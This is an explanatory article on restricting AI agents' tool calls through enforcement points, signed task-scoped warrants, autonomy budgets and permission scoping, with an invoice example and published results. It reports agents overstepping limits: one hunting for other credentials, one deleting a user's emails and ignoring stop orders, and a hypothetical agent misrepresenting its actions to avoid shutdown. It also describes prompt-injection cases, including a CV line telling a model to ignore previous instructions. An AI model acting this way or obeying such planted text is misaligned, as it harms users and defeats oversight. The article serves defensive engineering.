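# Warrants, Autonomy Budgets and Escalation Gates: Limiting What AI Agents May Do

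## How AI agents act, and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools to complete a task. On its own, a language model only produces text. Tools are ordinary functions that turn some of that text into an effect, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. The principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, is often busy with something else while the tools run.

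Each tool call, meaning one request to run a named function with particular arguments, passes through ordinary software that can check it before it takes effect. Engineers have built several kinds of limit around this check. Deny-by-default tool registration restricts an agent to the tools on a standing list, and the software refuses everything else. A warrant is a short-lived, usually signed grant that names the tools and argument values allowed for one task. An autonomy budget caps how much an agent may do in total, whether in calls, money, time or irreversible effect, before a person has to renew it. An escalation gate is a rule that holds certain calls until a person or another authorised reviewer decides on them.

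### The agent loop

Suppose a principal asks an agent to pay one electricity bill. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model that request along with the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. The model replies with a structured request that names a payment function and fills in the payee and the amount. No money moves until the harness reads this structured request and runs the function. The harness then appends the result, perhaps a confirmation number or an error, to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The model replies with either another tool request, such as one to email a receipt, or an ordinary message to the user, which ends the loop.

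Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and adds that a model could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by this loop, so a system without one does not count. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can cycle indefinitely and run up costs unless the harness imposes a stopping rule.

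The useful time for a safeguard to act is after the model requests a tool call and before the function runs. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that permits, refuses or holds each call at this stage. It can inspect the tool's name, the arguments and any records the operator keeps about the task, and it works without the model's cooperation.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data systems, calls this gap the "execution boundary" and claims that enforcement is possible nowhere else. That is slightly too strong, because the proxy (a program that stands between an agent and its tools) that Uppala built in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) also acts earlier, by leaving forbidden tools off the list the model receives. The proxy checks again when a call arrives, because a model can name a tool it was never shown, either by inventing the name or by copying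 it from text an attacker planted. Filtering the list alone would only make forbidden calls less likely. The proxy adds little delay. On a single test machine, its median processing time for a tool-list request was about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with half a second or more for a typical response from a language model.

A check can limit only the actions that pass through it, and security engineers use the term complete mediation for the condition that every action does. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a customer's software usually sees those calls only after they have finished. A check in the customer's harness comes too late to stop them, so the customer's main decision is whether to enable such a tool at all. Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that confines what a command can touch, similarly covers only the built-in tool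 for running shell commands. Bolin notes that tools users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

### Why a prompt makes a request and an outside check sets a limit

A principal could write "ask me before paying anything over 500 dollars" in the agent's instructions. The agent will often comply, but there is a weakness in how the instruction reaches the model. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that the operator's instructions, the agent's stored memory and the results of earlier tool calls all enter the model as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next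 token.

An instruction in the prompt makes a bad call less likely but doesn't rule it out. A check outside the model compares the amount with 500 and blocks the call if the amount is higher, regardless of what the model has just read.

Uppala gave three models 200 tasks designed so that the most relevant tool was one the agent had no authority to use. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer demanded an urgent $5,000 refund from an agent restricted to analytics. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The proxy removes the forbidden tools, so with it in place the rate was necessarily zero for all three models.

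The middle figures come from a test that forced each model to choose a tool, so no model could decline. A separate test allowed models to decline and used requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Under prompt instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, while Llama held back in only 13%. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to how today's strongest models behave. The reason for the zero, however, does not depend on which model an operator connects.

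The wording of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) clearly matters too. Leong planted false records in agents' memory that ordered them to delete files. Under a permissive prompt, one fixed wording of the attack produced a delete call in 40% to 100% of trials on the vulnerable models. Under a restrictive prompt that granted read-only access and prohibited deletion, 15 models facing a varied set of attacks made the call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. The whole gap can't be attributed to the prompt, because the attacks also differed between the two tests, but a firm instruction seems to reduce deletions considerably. A rate near 2% may be tolerable for accidental errors, but it is much less tolerable when an attacker can keep trying.

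A prompt can also fail with no attacker present. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to fit the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The shorter version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. It continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until she reached the computer.

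Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's original instruction and her later orders to stop were text for the model to read and could not block a command. A rule at an enforcement point would still have applied after the compaction, because it would not have been part of the conversation.

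Telling a model about its limits can still help. Codex includes a description of its sandbox in the prompt, and a model given these rules should waste fewer calls on actions the sandbox will block.

### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about using a second model to screen the actions of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might attempt a harmful call.

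The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym's rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

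In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. It might treat a shared resource as a disposable test copy.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to redirect what the agent does. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may treat the line as a command. The attack is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases can reliably separate commands from data. David C doubts that language models will ever be able to do the same. He advises assuming that an attacker could use every tool the model can call, and relying on safeguards outside the model to restrict what those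 tools can do.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down.

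These causes call for different remedies inside the model, and a filter that searches for malicious text would miss the overeager agent and the mistaken one, since neither has read any. At the enforcement point, as Anthropic observes, the remedy is always to block the action. The check does not have to establish why the agent made the call, but it must recognise from the call and its circumstances that the action is not allowed. This is easy for a forbidden tool and much harder for a permitted tool used wrongly.

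### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it in a short list of design principles for secure systems in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Mistakes and attacks will happen, and least privilege limits the damage they can do to what the permissions allow.

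Agents make the principle harder to follow. The developer of a conventional program fixes its steps in advance and can list the permissions they need. An agent picks its steps as it goes, which tempts whoever deploys it to grant every permission it might need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. In this pattern, which security engineers call a confused deputy, a party with little authority gets a more privileged one to act for it.

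The permissions in that scenario are too broad and last too long. An agent may need access to contract files on Monday but not on Tuesday, yet a permission granted at start-up remains in force on both days. The guidance warns against checking permissions only at start-up, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval, and treats checking at each call as safer. Applied strictly, least privilege limits which tools an agent may use, what values it may put into a call, and how long it may keep making calls.

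### The invoice example

A small accounts job serves as the example for each of the different limits. An agent must pay 12 invoices from five approved suppliers, totaling 18,400 dollars. Two of the invoices exceed 3,000 dollars, at 4,000 and 3,400, and the other ten total 11,000 dollars. The agent has three registered tools: `read_records`, which looks up stored records; `send_email`, which sends a message; and `pay_invoice`, which makes a payment.

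## Task-scoped warrants: what they contain and how they are checked

A warrant for the job can limit the payees and amounts for which the invoice agent may call `pay_invoice`. A list of registered tools would let the agent call it for any payee and any amount.

### From capabilities to signed tokens

The idea dates from 1966, when researchers at MIT were designing computers that many people's programs would share. Their design gave each running computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. The computation could not access anything missing from the list. It could pass a capability to another computation that it controlled, with the same permissions or fewer. This rule is an early form of attenuation, which means deriving a new grant from an existing one without adding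 authority.

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident that convinced him capabilities were necessary. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let the compiler write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

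The compiler had authority from two sources, its own directory permission and the user's permissions, and couldn't specify which one it was using for each file. In Hardy's remedy, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The capability identifies the file and permits writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give. An agent with a standing right to pay anyone is in the compiler's position whenever it reads a payee's name in a document that an attacker could have written.

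Services spread across the internet can't keep capability lists in protected memory as a single operating system can, so the grant has to travel with the request in a form that its holder can't forge. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed credentials, called macaroons, that are as easy to deploy as web cookies and that any holder can narrow. The service first computes a code from the credential's identifier and a secret key. A holder who wants to add a restriction, such as an earlier expiry time, computes a new code from the restriction, using the old code as the key, and passes on the new code but not the old one. Later holders can't recover the old code, so they can't remove the restriction. The drawback is that anyone who can check a macaroon can also issue one, because checking requires the original secret key.

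Biscuit, a later open-source format, uses public-key signatures instead. A checker needs only the public key, which can't be used to forge a token. Biscuit expresses its restrictions in a variant of the logic language Datalog, so each checker has to run a logic engine to evaluate them.

### A draft standard for agents

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adapts these ideas to tool calls. An Attenuating Authorization Token, the draft's name for a warrant, takes its restrictions from a short list of types that ordinary code can compare without a logic engine. Its holder must also prove at every call that it has a private key. The format extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to a service on someone's behalf.

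The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual and works at Tenuo, the company behind the reference implementation. As of October 2026, no working group had adopted the draft, and the latest version on the IETF's page was dated 15 June. That version expires on 17 December 2026.

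The format is far from settled. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another token that a client can narrow and pass on without contacting the server that issued the original. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes a third. The field names may well change, but any such format will need most of the checks that Niyikiza sets out.

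### A warrant for the invoice job

A real token under the draft is a block of signed JSON, a common text format for structured data. Put into readable form, a warrant for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
WARRANT W1
  Signed by      the company's authorisation server
  Holder         the invoice agent (public key A)
  Issued         09:00        Expires  10:00
  Depth          0, maximum 2
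  Parent         none
  Allowed calls
    read_records   record:    one of the 12 invoices
                              or 5 supplier files
    pay_invoice    invoice:   one of INV-01 to INV-12
                   supplier:  one of the 5 approved suppliers
                   amount:    above 0, at most 4,000
    send_email     recipient: one of the 5 suppliers' addresses
                   body:      any value
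```

Each line above the allowed calls corresponds to one or two fields in the draft. The identifier W1 goes in `jti`, the signer in `iss`, and the holder's public key in `cnf`. The issue and expiry times are `iat` and `exp`. `del_depth` records how many times holders have passed the authority on, and `del_max_depth` records how many times they may. A derived warrant also has `par_hash`, a cryptographic fingerprint of its parent. The allowed calls go in `authorization_details`, a field that Niyikiza takes from an existing OAuth standard.

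The draft has nine types of argument constraint. Four require a value to equal a given value, fall within a numerical range, appear on a list or be absent from a list. For arguments that are themselves lists, one type requires certain items and another permits only certain items. A wildcard accepts any value. The last two types combine other constraints; one requires a value to satisfy all of them, and the other requires it to satisfy at least one.

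Niyikiza's March 2026 version also used text patterns, such as one matching any file path that begins with `/data/`. The June version leaves patterns out of the core list. Anyone who wants a richer type must register it with a procedure that always finishes, gives the same answer in every implementation, and never accepts a looser constraint as a tighter one.

If a warrant constrains any argument of a tool, the enforcement point must refuse any call that includes an argument the warrant does not list. Suppose `pay_invoice` also accepts an optional `bank_account` argument that overrides the supplier's stored details. A manipulated agent could name an approved supplier and a correct amount, then add an attacker's account number. W1 doesn't list `bank_account`, so the enforcement point refuses the call. It also refuses a call that leaves out a listed argument, because the tool could replace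 a missing amount with a default that nobody considered.

If a warrant lists a tool without constraints, the agent may call that tool with any arguments. The warrant's writer can easily overlook this and give the agent more freedom than intended.

A warrant may also contain a constraint type that the enforcement point doesn't recognise, perhaps because the issuer uses newer software. The enforcement point must then refuse the call, because skipping the constraint would silently remove a restriction the issuer intended.

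Niyikiza recommends that systems accept no warrant with a lifetime over 90 days, and that lifetimes be much shorter in practice. The original warrant should last about as long as the job, and the warrant an agent presents for a tool call should last about as long as that call. Short lifetimes matter more for warrants than for ordinary logins because the draft provides no way to cancel a single warrant early.

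### Passing on a narrower warrant

The invoice agent can have a sub-agent pay the ten smaller invoices without returning to the authorisation server. It writes a new warrant with the sub-agent's public key as the holder, adds the fingerprint of W1, and signs the new warrant with its own private key.

```
WARRANT W2
  Signed by      the invoice agent (key A)
  Holder         the payment sub-agent (public key B)
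  Issued         09:10        Expires  09:30
  Depth          1, maximum 2
  Parent         fingerprint of W1
  Allowed calls
    pay_invoice    invoice:   one of the 10 smaller invoices
                   supplier:  one of the 5 approved suppliers
                   amount:    above 0, at most 3,000
```

The sub-agent cannot read records, send email, or do anything with the invoices for 4,000 and 3,400 dollars. Niyikiza sets six conditions, or invariants, that a chain of warrants must satisfy.

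| Invariant | Condition | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation authority | The parent's holder signed the new warrant | Key A, named in W1, signed W2 |
| Depth | Depth rises by exactly one at each step and stays within the maximum, which holders may lower but not raise | W2 is at depth 1 of 2 |
| Lifetime | The new warrant expires no later than its parent | 09:30 is before 10:00 |
| Capability | The parent allows every call that the new warrant allows | W2 has fewer tools, fewer invoices and a lower maximum |
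| Linkage | The new warrant contains the fingerprint of one particular parent | W2 contains W1's fingerprint |
| Proof of possession | Whoever presents the chain signs with the last holder's private key | The sub-agent signs each payment request with key B |

The capability condition does most of the work. If C(W) is the set of all calls that a warrant W allows, each call being a tool together with its arguments, the condition is

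C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

These sets are usually infinite, so a checker compares the two warrants constraint by constraint, under fixed rules, rather than call by call. A child's range must lie inside the parent's, its list of permitted values must be a subset of the parent's, and its list of excluded values must include every value the parent excludes. A child may drop a whole tool. But if the parent constrains the arguments of a tool the child keeps, the child must constrain exactly the same arguments. Adding one would not narrow the warrant, because the child would then require an argument that the parent forbids, and the two warrants would have no calls in common.

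The rules sometimes reject a warrant that really is narrower. If the invoice agent replaced W1's range for `amount` with a list of ten exact sums, all below 4,000, the check would fail, because the draft has no rule for a list derived from a range and treats any pair of types without a rule as a widening. Occasional needless refusals are a reasonable trade-off for a comparison that different programs can carry out identically.

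Linkage uses the fingerprint to tie W2 to W1. The invoice agent might hold two warrants under the same key, one for this month's invoices and one for an unrelated job with similar permissions. Without the fingerprint, someone could detach W2 from W1 and present it under the other job's warrant, where different approvals might apply. W2 would allow no new calls, but the record of who authorised its calls, and for what, would be wrong.

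### How the enforcement point checks a call

At 09:15 the sub-agent asks to pay one of the approved suppliers 1,150 dollars for INV-07. It presents W1 and W2 with a signed request. The enforcement point runs the checks in a fixed order and refuses the call at the first failure.

1. It refuses an empty chain, a chain that repeats an identifier, and anything above its size limits. Niyikiza recommends 64 kilobytes for one warrant and 256 for a chain.
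2. It verifies W1's signature against the public keys it already trusts, and only then reads the rest of W1. The warrant must have depth 0, no parent and an expiry time still in the future.
3. It verifies W2's signature with key A and tests W2 against W1 for delegation authority, depth, lifetime, capability and linkage. In a longer chain it repeats this for each neighbouring pair.
4. It confirms that the number of warrants matches the depth recorded in the last one.
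5. It compares the call with W2. The tool must appear there, the call must contain exactly the arguments that W2 lists, and each value must satisfy its constraint.
6. It verifies the signed request with key B. The request must name W2, the tool and the same arguments, with a timestamp within about 30 seconds of the enforcement point's clock.

The payment passes, so the tool runs. The enforcement point doesn't need to contact the authorisation server, because the server's public key is enough to verify the whole chain.

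Suppose one invoice contains a planted instruction for the sub-agent to pay 9,000 dollars to a sixth supplier. If the sub-agent makes that call under W2, the enforcement point refuses it at step 5 because W2 allows neither the supplier nor the amount.

The sub-agent could also try to pass on more authority than it has. It has key B, and W2 leaves room for one more level, so it writes W3 for a helper agent, adds the sixth supplier and raises the maximum to 9,000 dollars. Even if W3's signature, depth, expiry time and fingerprint are all correct, the enforcement point refuses the chain at step 3, because the new supplier is missing from W2's list and 9,000 dollars is above the 3,000-dollar maximum.

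Cryptography proves who wrote each link, but it therefore doesn't stop a holder from writing a wider warrant on its own. The comparison at step 3 catches the widening. Each warrant in Niyikiza's format states its whole scope, so an enforcement point that skips the comparison provides no containment. Macaroons don't need the comparison because a holder can only add restrictions to those already present. The March version listed "cryptographically enforced attenuation" as a design goal, which the June version changed to the more accurate "verifiable attenuation".

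These comparison rules are the new part of the design, and Niyikiza is still verifying them formally. An automated search found no counterexample among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values, but a larger case could still reveal a flaw.

### What proof of possession adds

The signature at step 6 prevents anyone without the private key from using a copied warrant. Warrants are easy to copy in agent systems because they may pass through the model's context, the results of tool calls and messages between agents.

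An eavesdropper who captures a signed request could still resend it within about a minute. This could repeat a payment, so Niyikiza requires the enforcement point to remember the requests it has accepted and refuse duplicates for any call with side effects. Searches don't need this check because repeating them does no harm. Refusing duplicates is the only part of the scheme that requires enforcement points to share memory.

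Proof of possession protects against theft but does little against manipulation. If planted text leads the sub-agent to pay INV-07 a second time, the sub-agent's software can sign a new request that passes the enforcement point's checks. The draft does not limit how many permitted calls an agent makes, so an autonomy budget must set that limit.

In a reply on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) pointed out another gap. W1 remains valid after the invoice agent derives W2, so the sub-agent could send W1 back to the invoice agent. The sub-agent cannot use W1 because it lacks key A, but the invoice agent has that key and might act on a request that seems to arrive with proper authority. The verification steps cover only what reaches an enforcement point, so developers have to decide how agents should treat warrants they receive from one another.

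### AgentCap: a separate token for each call

Niyikiza's warrant can exist before the job starts and cover all of it. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead authorizes calls one at a time, after the model proposes them. Developers write a standing policy, and a policy engine compares each proposed call with it. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

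AgentCap's tokens include several rules that Niyikiza's format lacks. In the sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, has a call budget of one, and requires the agent to already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The policy can also forbid combinations of permissions. For example, it can prevent an agent with access to sensitive data from also holding permission to send messages outside the company. Each of these rules depends on what else the agent has done or holds, which a list of allowed argument values cannot express.

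On delegation AgentCap is the less flexible of the two. A delegated token must keep the parent's action *a* and resource *r*. Its budget *b* and expiry time *e* may stay the same or shrink, and its remaining delegation depth *d* must fall:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

W2 passes on the right to pay only some invoices, up to a lower amount, which a supervising agent cannot do under this rule.

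AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. The policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions, and others as untrusted, such as the free text of a retrieved document. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, the engine does not issue a token. In the invoice job, the agent could pay only suppliers the user had named, unless the policy's author marked the supplier field in the company's own records as trusted.

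The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default, the score starts at 0.8, loses 30% of its value after each suspicious event, including a refused call, and rises by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal event. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money. One refusal, even for an honest mistake, lowers the score to 0.56, and by this arithmetic the agent would need 79 normal events before it could send money again.

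### How AgentCap performed

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 attacked versions. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, from which they built 51 clean ones. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with and without AgentCap. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

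| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Drop in completion with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0.0% | 75.7%, 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0.0% | 73.0%, 65.4% | 5.9 points |

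The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fell into three groups. In the first, the attacker wanted only a misleading written answer, which checks on tool calls cannot prevent. In the second, the attacker used a tool-call argument that the policy did not protect. In the third, the harmful value came through a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted.

Suresh and Gao froze their policies before the tests, so the gaps that let attacks through with GPT-4o were presumably still there when they ran GPT-5.4. The newer model just didn't make the calls that would have exploited them. The zeros therefore depend on both the model and the policy, and attacks could succeed with a different model or a more persistent attacker.

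AgentCap blocked a moderate amount of legitimate work, because it refuses calls that lack a prerequisite or contain a value the trusted sources do not support. Progent, a rival system in which the model writes its own restrictions for each task, blocked more. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks without an attack, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Progent often failed because its restrictions did not allow for an argument that the task needed.

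Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading the tool definitions and the descriptions of the users' tasks, but a company deploying an agent rarely knows its users' requests in advance. They did avoid rules aimed at particular attacks. They ran each condition only once, so small differences, such as GPT-4o's 1.3-point gain under attack on AgentDojo, may be noise. The attacks were the same with and without AgentCap, so the results do not measure how well it works against an attacker who has studied the policy and looks for its gaps.

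Five smaller staged scenarios tested individual parts of the design. In one, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler version that limited only lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. In the two delegation scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle. Writing a consistent policy may be harder. Suresh and Gao's analysis tool found that one customer-service policy made deleting a customer impossible, because one rule required a permission that another forbade.

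### The broker experiment

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) focus on delegation between agents and leave out the model. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, and test whether the surrounding software still contains the damage.

Their enforcement point is a broker of about 160 lines of Python. An agent that wants to delegate must return to the broker, which issues a new, narrower token tied to the identity of the receiving program. Niyikiza's agents can delegate offline. Requiring the broker for each delegation lets it refuse at any step, but no agent can delegate while the broker is down. The broker can also cancel a token and all tokens derived from it.

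For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a system based on common practice, in which one broad credential passes unchanged from agent to agent and the model alone decides what to do. They ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limited an agent's authority by default.

They then staged four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent seeking more permissions than its task needed, and a compromised sub-agent. The broker blocked all four, while the comparison system blocked none. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as stripping a restriction from a token or using an expired one, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In a further test, an attacker who could also present the victim's program identity successfully used a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi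 had expected this, since the scheme relies on other software to establish that identity.

In a simulation of 2,000 randomly generated delegations at an imaginary company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the broad credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker. Both numbers follow almost directly from the set-up, because the broad credential allowed every action by definition and the simulated tasks covered 1.5 actions on average. The test confirms that the broker's code works as designed and that the reachable damage depends on the size of the task, not the size of the company. It doesn't measure how narrow real tasks would be. The 200,000 rejected forgeries are also weak evidence, since random guesses almost never defeat a sound signature, and the 11 deliberate attacks are more informative.

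Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, but the broker handled only simple pairs of a tool and a resource. A working system would have to translate real calls, with all their arguments, into that form, and a translation error could let a harmful call through. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined or run it with a live model, so they have no figures on how often it would block useful work. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

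## Choosing what a warrant covers, and the harm still possible within it

An enforcement point applies whatever warrant it receives, including one that is far too broad. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks agents' actions against a grant much like a warrant. With a tight grant, the system blocked all 45 staged attacks. Adding one external web address to the grant, as a developer might for convenience, let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, even though the checking code was unchanged.

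### Who writes the scope

A warrant's scope is the set of calls it allows. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that set permissions for individual users and sorted them by how a user's wishes become rules. In some, the user writes the exact rules. In others, ordinary code turns the user's choices into rules, or a model converts a policy the user has written in plain language. In five, the user supplies no policy, and a model predicts the rules from the request and its context. None of the 21 systems requires little work from the user while also defining its rules formally and enforcing them with ordinary code.

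A person who approves a scope can easily overlook a missing limit. The security analysis *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) includes a staged example using the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by agents. A malicious merchant's quote leads a shopping agent to draft a mandate, AP2's word for a warrant, with a higher price limit than the user intended and no limit on who receives the money. A sub-agent that should compare the draft with the user's request accepts both changes. The recommended remedy is an approval screen that shows the exact maximum price and warns the user when the mandate doesn't restrict who can be paid.

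Fixed rules take less effort because an administrator writes them once for each role, but a role covers many different tasks. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared role-level and task-level permissions using 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Rules for each department removed 27.9% of the access that an agent with every permission would have. Adding a classifier that predicted the permissions each task required from its description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

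That second figure includes permissions the classifier should have left in place. RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained for the job, granted something unnecessary in 23% of test tasks and withheld something necessary in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted something unnecessary more often, in 42% of tasks, but withheld something necessary in only 11%. Before the tests, Noyan had set a standard for real use, which included a requirement that the model withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the standard at any setting. An attacker who can alter the task description can also lead the classifier to grant too much.

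An orchestrating agent can set the scope for its sub-agents, as the invoice agent did when it wrote W2. Attenuation stops it from granting more than it has, but it may still grant more than a sub-agent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports tests in which only 59.9% of the tool permissions and 35.4% of the file permissions that the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B assigned were appropriate. Training on examples that linked each step of a job to its tools and files raised these figures to 73.3% and 59.5%. The trained model also completed more tasks, 56.6% compared with 45.0% before training.

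*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two plans for the same task can require different permissions, so even a perfect understanding of the request would not determine what the warrant should cover. The invoice agent might take a supplier's email address from the invoice or look it up in the supplier's file. A warrant that exactly fits the second plan includes access to supplier files that the first plan doesn't need.

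### Turning a written task into permissions

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026) built PAuth, a system in which the text of the task serves as the authorisation. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check her Citi credit card balance and, if it is over 1,000 dollars, to pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. She signs the text so that the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.

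A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Chase never runs this program. Ordinary code extracts only the parts that determine the transfer, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice allows a transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, if that balance is over 1,000 dollars.

Chase can't rely on the agent to report the balance honestly, so Citi returns it in a signed envelope that also records the call that produced it. Chase verifies Citi's signature and, if the balance is 1,200 dollars, accepts a transfer of a quarter of that, 300 dollars, to Citi. If the agent tries to send 301 dollars, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user whether to proceed. A warrant with fixed values could not have set this limit, because nobody had looked up the balance when the task began.

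The model that writes the program receives the signed task and the tool descriptions but not the documents the agent reads later, so instructions planted in those documents can't reach it. This reduces privacy somewhat, since every server involved receives the full text of the task.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 altered calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool, or skipped a condition. When the task descriptions included every necessary detail, all 100 tasks ran without PAuth asking the user anything. PAuth stopped all 634 altered calls to ask the user about them.

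*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), designed for groups of agents, chooses permissions by search. A text encoder, a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, processes the description of every available permission in advance. When a request arrives, the encoder converts it too, and the system selects the closest permissions, up to a maximum of *k*. It stops early if the similarity drops sharply from one permission to the next. It then writes the selected permissions into a macaroon.

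The choice of *k* trades failed tasks against excess authority. These results come from a test set with 1,217 tools, in which no request needed more than three:

| Maximum permissions (*k*) | Requests that received everything they needed | Share of granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

At *k* = 10, about one request in eleven fails because it lacks a permission, and three quarters of the permissions the system grants are unneeded. That excess is still small compared with what the agent would have if it were given all 1,217 tools. The search takes about 17 milliseconds. With 3,176 tools, it found everything needed for 92.3% of requests.

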